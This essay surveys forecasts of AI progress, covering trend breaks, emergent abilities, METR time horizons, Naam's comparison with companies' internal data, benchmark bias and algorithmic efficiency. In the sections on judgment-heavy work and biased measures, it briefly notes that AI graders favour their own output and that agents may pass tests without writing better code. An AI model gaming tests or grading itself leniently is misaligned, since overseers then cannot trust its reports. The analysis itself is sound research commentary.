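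Money can also push a measure well beyond what anyone needs. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. After the tallest pyramid was built, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Progress doesn't always speed up after a jump. If a surge of spending caused the jump and the spending then levels off, a long pause seems at least as likely as faster progress.

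The most important cause of breaks in arguments about AI is feedback, in which a technology speeds up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson accepted that inventions lead to further inventions, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. But he thought this had always happened gradually, over decades or centuries, and expected the same of AI.

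Whether feedback looks gradual depends on its strength. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If it grows in proportion to the square of its size, then

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t)

where x₀ is the starting level and k sets the strength of the feedback. On this curve, called a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next takes two and the one after that takes one, and the formula gives an infinite value after eight years. There is no jump anywhere on the curve. Someone with annual data would nevertheless see years of moderate growth followed by something that looks very much like a break.

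Real quantities run into limits before they reach infinity. The ships of Britain's Royal Navy grew along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but they then seem to have grown little for a while. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Feedback can also fade if each improvement is harder to find than the last. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so people can try to measure how strong this feedback is.

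How often a trend jumps also depends on what it measures. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features, such as the size of ships, compared with 0.7 for everything else. This may be because people search hard for improvements in the things they care about most, and usually find many small ones. For example, cost-effectiveness may improve more smoothly than power per kilogram. If the pattern holds for AI, single skills should jump more often than broad measures such as a capability index.

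### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Pretraining loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so it can fall smoothly even when some of those predictions improve abruptly. If a model learns thousands of skills, each suddenly but at different times, the loss falls steadily. The loss curve then shows that the model is improving, but not which skill it will learn next.

Some abilities also look abrupt because a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step of a 20-step calculation right 80% of the time will complete the whole calculation about 1% of the time. At 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95%, 36%, and at 99%, 82%. The accuracy per step improves gradually, but anyone who marks only the final answers sees almost no success and then a rapid rise. The rise looks even sharper because developers train models in large increases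 in size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as GPT-2, and its accuracy on simple arithmetic had already risen partway by the time anyone tested it.

In 2022 researchers described a number of such abilities as "emergent", meaning that they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the apparent jumps could come from the scoring. An all-or-nothing mark can make steady improvement look like a jump, as in the 20-step calculation. But other researchers later found abilities that seemed to appear only once a model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

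Later work approached the question by trying to predict the scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that a simple power law described accuracy well:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled Q so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and the largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. An older method predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Its errors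 were about three times as large because mistakes in the first step carry over into the second.

This is good evidence for extending trends in test scores, but the same formula can also produce what appears to be a sudden arrival. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5 and that a model trained with one unit of compute scores 5%.

| Training compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008% |
| 1 | 5% |
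| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

A developer with results at 1 and 10 could predict the rest of the table, but one whose largest model was at 0.1 would see only failures and could not estimate A or α. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because the results were too erratic to fit. They also say that prediction becomes reliable only above some amount of compute, which varies by task, and that scores on tests with several parts or a pass mark can still change in steps. The formula is therefore much better at predicting how fast an ability will improve than when it will first appear. It also covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning behind later reasoning models.

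### Yudkowsky and Christiano on GPT-3

Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expects AI to progress without large jumps and thinks forecasters should generally extend trends, while Yudkowsky expects the most important developments to arrive abruptly. They disagreed about what GPT-3 had shown, and Christiano said it was much closer to what he had expected than to Yudkowsky's view.

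A participant who sided with Christiano had plotted how well successive language models predicted a standard collection of text. By that measure, GPT-3 was a small jump, ahead of the trend by only a year or two of ordinary progress.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that people cared about GPT-3 because it could do things such as pick up a new task from a few examples, not because of its score for predicting text. No chart had shown at what score such abilities would appear. He added that trends continue only if someone keeps finding new methods. Go programs, for instance, kept improving steadily because DeepMind's AlphaGo arrived after the older approach had stalled. A line drawn through the results of both methods looks smooth, but it doesn't explain why the new one arrived in time or show that another will.

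Yudkowsky said he found it hard to agree on bets with Christiano partly because the quantities that changed smoothly had no known connection to the events he worried about. He gave the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who correctly predicted how much computing power would be available around 2010, but whose prediction did not show when human-level AI would arrive. He also said that milestones are hard to define even afterwards, and much harder to define in advance.

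Christiano replied that he was happy to predict revenue, jobs or any benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should propose better measures if these were the wrong ones. His side also drew the opposite lesson from GPT-3. Pessimists had expected the gains from larger models to stop, but the gains had continued, as someone extending the trend would have predicted.

Both men had a point, but neither had much of a forecasting record. Christiano's side admitted that it knew of nobody who in 2018 had predicted GPT-3's particular abilities. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave about 8%. It happened, which favours Yudkowsky, though one result at those odds is weak evidence. The results of Krajewski and colleagues favour Christiano on benchmarks where models have already begun to succeed.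 Yudkowsky's doubts about the timing of new abilities have held up better, as the AI researchers' guess of 2054 for a famous mathematical problem illustrates.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A long lack of progress can also look like a limit. The 3-SAT problem gives a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and asks whether any choice of values satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so each extra variable doubles the work. Better algorithms reduce this to about 2^(cn), where c is less than one, and for decades computer scientists measured progress by how small they could make c.

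| Year | Best value of c |
|---|---|
| Trying every combination | 1 |
| 1985 | 0.694 |
| 1999 | 0.415 |
| 2010 | 0.404 |
| 2018 | 0.386 |

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that c can never go below some fixed value greater than zero. The slow progress of the next two decades fitted the hypothesis, and researchers relied on it to derive many results about the difficulty of other problems. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, including a stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

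In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Leaving aside a smaller factor, the new algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power that grows like

n log log n / √(log n)

The ratio of this to n shrinks towards zero as n increases, so no fixed c above zero can be a lower bound. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker version, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which one of the company's internal Claude models discovered. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler one from a month later.

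The AI Impacts method gives a rough idea of how far this was from the trend. Between 1999 and 2018, the best c fell by about 0.0015 a year. At that rate, reaching zero would have taken about another 250 years, but it took eight. An exponential fit would have predicted that c would never reach zero.

As with nuclear weapons, the size of the jump depends on the measure. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Programs that solve practical 3-SAT problems therefore gain nothing from it. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods those programs already use.

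The 30 K ceiling on superconductors was based on a theory, while the Exponential Time Hypothesis was based mostly on the failure of capable people to find faster algorithms. That failure is evidence of how hard the problem is for those people and the methods they know, but weaker evidence of what a new kind of researcher will find. It is still useful evidence, and the hypothesis is memorable precisely because it fell. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems earlier that October, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) pointed out that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

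Fortnow's own forecasts went wrong in the same way. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in his papers, and within five years it was finding proofs itself. He has now given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still believes P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

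## The case that the charts measure the wrong thing

People who extend trends and people who expect breaks mostly agree that the charts show real changes in ability. A third group doubts this. If a test measures something other than useful work, a steady trend or a sudden break in its results may reflect the test more than the AI. The doubt matters most for METR's time horizon chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group behind *AI 2027* has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

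### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist known for early forecasts of cheap solar power and batteries. In 2026 he wrote a sceptical essay about self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* OpenAI and Google later published data on how well AI systems did the work of the companies' own employees, and in November of that year Naam compared these data with the charts.

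He begins by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. Because the index rises in step with the logarithm of the horizon, the models that have both measurements define a line:

log h = u + vC

Here C is the index score, h is the time horizon, and u and v are constants. The line gives an estimate of the horizon METR would find for any model with an index score. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, which are shorter than the usual 50% ones. A March note by METR (2026) gives the relation between them, where β again sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

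h₈₀ = h₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β)

Naam then asks what length of task the same companies' agents complete 80% of the time in real work, and divides the projected horizon by that length.

| Source of the projected horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best model on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |

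The projection in the last row is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario or the METR trend implied.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) takes them from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two rates gives these horizons:

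| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% figures are close to Naam's 12 minutes, though they extend the curve well beyond the data. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast, but the horizon at 80% barely moved. Naam's claim that real progress is much slower therefore depends heavily on the success rate he chose. There are good reasons to choose 80%, since people who delegate work want to rely on the result, but an 80% horizon is much more sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length.

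### How alike the tasks are

One of Naam's three objections to his comparison is that the index may not be the best measure to convert. That doesn't seem to matter much, because METR's direct measurement, which Faisal reports as about a working week, shows a similar gap. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, it is eight hours, roughly 30 times the 16 minutes in the table.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This could inflate the last row of Naam's table, but not the first, which compares each company's data with scores for matching models. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he urges it to do so. Anthropic has instead published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI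 explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so nobody can convert the figure into a time horizon.

The remaining objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is more serious. METR knows that most of its tasks are possible because people have completed them. But a researcher at OpenAI may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to get a result from an idea that doesn't work. If a fraction q of tasks is impossible, an agent must succeed at 0.8/(1 − q) of the others to reach 80% overall. Suppose the 80% horizon would be a fifth of the 50% horizon if every task were possible, which is about the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.2. At 15% it shrinks by a factor of 5, and at 19% by a factor of 32, which would account for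 nearly all of Naam's ratio for OpenAI. At 20% or more, the agent can't reach 80% overall, however short the tasks are.

The same 19% would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, so a gap of roughly tenfold would remain. Impossible tasks could explain that gap only if they were much more common among long tasks than short ones.

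The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI system classifies the outcome of each task, and OpenAI leaves out those where the outcome is uncertain. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. An employee who knows the code usually works faster than an outsider, so the same job could count as one hour at OpenAI and several hours at METR.

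Human help also complicates the comparison. In the six months before September, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates count only tasks that agents finished alone, so a researcher who steps in early to save time lowers the rate even if the agent would have succeeded. This may partly explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Being able to do such tasks, sometimes with help, is a much lower standard than finishing 80% of them alone.

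Results also vary widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen than for software tasks. A 33-fold gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's is therefore no larger than gaps METR had already found between kinds of task. Naam's data are good evidence that a long METR horizon doesn't carry over to everyday research work, but much weaker evidence for the exact ratios.

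### Work that needs judgment

Code allows a more direct comparison because people can review the same work that a test has graded. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and it counts a solution as correct if the changed code passes the project's tests. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, researchers asked maintainers of the projects whether they would accept changes written by recent AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. METR warns against reading benchmark scores as a direct measure of usefulness, but it adds that better prompting or human feedback might improve the result; a human programmer can usually revise a rejected change.

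In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks without a simple right answer to METR's tests. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Grades for evaluation design had still risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so a design apparently could pass the bar without being useful to METR.

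Language models that grade work also tend to favour their own output. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's internal data, in which one AI system judges whether another succeeded. If the judge counts some failures as successes, the gap between tests and real work is larger than Naam calculated.

Benjamin Todd (2026) accepts that AI is worse at tasks that are hard to check, but denies that this will hold it back for long. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, he argues that sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, and cites as an example LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though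 probably still fast.

METR's evaluation-design grades support Todd a little, since they improved noticeably in a year. But we can infer very little about a growth rate from a move between two grades on one kind of task. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-check work to stay difficult to establish. Todd's distinction is sound, but there isn't yet much data to measure the lag he estimates.

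### How tests lose touch with ability

Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, because people are slow and expensive graders. Naam argues that this selects for clear-cut problems and leaves out the messiness of real work. Developers also use automatic marking in reinforcement learning, so the skills that are easiest to test are often the ones that training improves most. A collection of such tests will therefore overstate a model's general ability, and combining them into an index doesn't remove the bias, because they all share it.

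A nearly solved test also can't separate strong models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In January, METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of its tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but only to 31. Suppose one model can solve 90% of such tasks and another 95%. On 31 tasks, the better model should solve one or two more, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about two. On the S-shaped curve behind the capability index, going from 90% to 95% takes as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 68%, so the test could easily miss real progress. METR added much longer tasks in its November update, partly to deal with this problem.

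Even with good tests, the scale of an index is partly a modelling choice. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts it with a thermometer, on which a rise of one degree means the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Nobody has shown that one point on an AI index always means the same gain in ability. The size of a point depends on the curve that converts ability into test scores. The table shows the gains in ability under three S-shaped curves for a benchmark on which the best score rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90% in successive years.

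| Assumed curve | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical, as in the capability index | 2.2 | 2.2 | Steady |
| Slow start, quick finish | 1.9 | 1.2 | Slowing |
| Quick start, slow finish | 1.2 | 1.9 | Speeding up |

The effect is smaller when many benchmarks overlap. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, and notes that index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the simple ranking of models. He worries more that designers write benchmarks to suit the models of the day. METR, for example, mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but might manage in one or two years. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, models could still seem to advance steadily. The index estimates each benchmark's range and can correct for this, but only if scores on every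 benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape.

The time horizon is measured in hours, but a gain in hours doesn't establish how much ability has improved. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If ability is proportional to hours, that step was larger than all previous progress in AI combined. If each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of ability, the step was a little more than one doubling, which is typical of a few months' progress.

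### When a biased measure still shows a change of rate

A faulty measure can still record a change in the rate of progress correctly. The measured horizon is the useful horizon multiplied by some bias, so on a logarithmic scale

measured growth = useful growth + growth in the bias

If a test overstates the useful horizon 20-fold every year, the chart shows the right growth rate, even though every point is far too high. If the overstatement rises from 10-fold to 40-fold in a year, the chart shows two extra doublings that don't reflect any gain in useful ability. A bias that stretches the whole scale evenly does less harm. The growth rate is wrong, but the chart will still show it doubling if progress really has become twice as fast.

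Maintainers rejected half of the code that passed the tests. If that share stays the same, a rise in the test score from 40% to 60% means that acceptable work rises from 20% to 30%, so both grow by half. But if agents learn to pass the tests without writing better code, and the rejected share rises to two-thirds, acceptable work stays at 20% despite the higher score. One survey of maintainers can't show which is happening, so METR would need to repeat it with newer models.

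Bias is least likely to stay constant when developers change what they train for. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an early version of METR's test had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six, and the essay suggests this was because developers were wary of teaching dangerous hacking skills at the time. A company that began training on such contests could sharply raise its model's time horizon without making the model better at most other work. The scale can also distort apparent growth as models move along it. Nguyen and Fithian found that in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI.

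The spread of reinforcement learning in 2024 was a much larger change of this kind. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but points out that they were concentrated in mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a version of WeirdML in which models have no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare. Lewis adds that the capability index and the time horizon may share the same distortion, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks. Faster progress in mathematics and programming would still be real and important, but the assumption that all other work sped up equally is doubtful.

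The bias in data from real work can also change over time. During 2026, OpenAI's researchers changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents. The rise from 23% to 46% overstates the models' improvement if the researchers became better at choosing suitable tasks, and understates it if they handed over harder work as the models improved, which OpenAI's September post suggests was common. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same sample of past tasks and having people grade the results.

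## How fast algorithms improve, and how steadily

Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of its training data. They can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the part of the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity.

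Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over two years, those rates compound to 9-fold and 3,600-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, a figure from a single 2024 study.

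### A scaling law with a time term

That study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), is the starting point for most later work. The researchers gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, collections of text that the field has long used to compare models. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a training run:

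L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow.

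The researchers then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

L = E + A / (N × exp(g_N(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × exp(g_D(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates g_N and g_D measure how fast each parameter and each token become more productive. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

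T = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

In the best fit, required compute halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or fell 2.8-fold a year. Earlier estimates for image recognition were somewhat slower. One found that required compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year, and another found that it halved every nine months.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equation by leaving out each result in turn and predicting it from the others. In the version they chose, a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. A few versions let α and β vary, so that the saving could depend on scale, and these predicted the results almost as well. The data therefore did not rule out savings that depend on scale, and whether they do later became the main point of dispute.

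Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a different problem. The equation treats all developers in a given year as equally good, but some have better methods, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the best developers also collect the most data, the fit attributes the effect of their skill to the data and understates algorithmic progress. The fit overstates progress if good methods lead developers to use less data.

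Whitfill found some evidence that the 2024 study overstated the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while the study estimated 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is a yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small inflates the rate ninefold. If the same error affected the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 study attributes its low β to the scale of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better developers used more data or less.

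In Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the study's lead author, Anson Ho, accepts that this objection could be devastating. The essay also uses updated data to give a much wider interval for the 2024 estimate, from 1.5- to 64-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made a similar statistical estimate in 2025 and got 3-fold, with an interval of 2 to 40.

### Training old methods against new ones

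Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 that they think the 2024 study implies.

The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher reverts one part of a modern model to an older version and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. The model was a small Transformer, the design that has dominated language modelling since about 2018. The parts tested included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers), the method for tracking word order, and the normalization that keeps internal values in a stable range. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute, and several saved almost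 nothing.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, gave 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Other studies estimate further gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold gain gives 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

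The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers ranging from about 1.6 million to 20–30 million parameters. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

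The gap widens because the curves have different slopes. For each design, the loss above the floor E follows a power law in compute:

L − E = a / C^s

Here C is training compute, a is a constant, and s measures how quickly the loss falls. Setting the losses of the old and new designs equal gives the new design's compute saving:

saving = G × C^γ, where γ = s_new / s_old − 1

G is another constant. If both designs have the same s, γ is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If the new design has a larger s, the saving grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues project that the Transformer's advantage grows by about 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies a γ of about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage about 2.2-fold. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that developers with larger compute budgets therefore gain more from the same improvement.

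The changes made to Transformers after 2017 did not have this property. When the researchers reverted four of them at once, the old and new curves stayed nearly parallel.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a corrected rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the Chinchilla model to show that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but their performance diverges at larger scales. The projected contributions for 2023, when a typical notable model used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, are as follows.

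| Source of the gain | Compute saving | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the scale-independent changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The 3,360-fold total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, but over 11 years the yearly rates are close, at 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold. The two studies differ much more about the cause. Efficiency simply rises with time in the 2024 equation, while in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues it rises mostly because developers applied two ideas at ever larger scales. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

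The rate therefore depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger Transformer every year without changing its design. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with the previous year's Transformer.

One change of design accounts for 72% of this total, which weakens the argument that progress is steady because it is the sum of many small improvements. The trend could still have looked smooth because compute grew smoothly. A new method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers could overlook it or recognize its value only after a much larger run.

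These results rest on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the projections extend five orders of magnitude beyond that. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multiples could change a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. It is also unclear whether developers followed the Kaplan recipe before 2022.

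The first version of the paper, from November 2025, projected a 21,400-fold gain at 2025's compute, and many later discussions use its figures. One of them, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, argues that the paper may even understate scale dependence. It cites two other studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with compute instead of staying at 2-fold, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

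### Better data or better models

Loss on a fixed collection of text largely does not capture progress in selecting better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this progress by pairing model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and training the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, instead of on loss.

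Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold, or about 1.2-fold a year. Multiplied, the savings come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe rarely needed a particular dataset to work.

The modest gain from models fits the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. The gain from data may be smaller for large models. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset came from a far larger collection, filtered by a classifier trained to pick pages that improve a model. Patel and Han think such filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can learn from more text, and strict filtering would mean training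 it on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering became harmful once there was enough compute. If that holds generally, the advantage of filtered data shrinks with scale, while the Transformer's advantage grows.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of it made larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable or within memory limits. A comparison at a fixed, small amount of compute doesn't measure that benefit.

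The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024, provides a public record of small-scale gains with the data held fixed. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Whoever reaches a loss of 3.28 fastest holds the record, and every record comes with its code and training curve. By early 2026 the best entries used roughly one-thirtieth of the compute of a baseline built to match GPT-2. Most records improved modestly on the one before.

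Entrants could use everything published since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, so it is reasonable to spread the gain over seven years, or about 1.6-fold a year. That is faster than the 1.2-fold a year for models in Patel and Han's experiment, perhaps because entrants tune their methods to one small target. The contest's founder expects that some tricks won't work in larger models.

### Byrnes's critique

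In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that people routinely exaggerate how much the core learning methods have improved. He separates these methods from better data, engineering that makes chips run more efficiently, techniques for handling longer texts, and changes such as reinforcement learning that add abilities instead of saving compute. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that the core methods have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

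Besides the eight-month halving time, Byrnes mainly disputes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold. Amodei was describing only the current rate, but Byrnes reads the rest of the passage as implying at least a 3,000-fold improvement over the seven years, and he finds even that implausible.

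He suspects double counting. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Someone inside the company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who counts the extra chips has already included it. A commenter replied with figures that support this, showing that large training runs used 30% to 55% of capacity between 2019 and 2025, with no strong upward trend.

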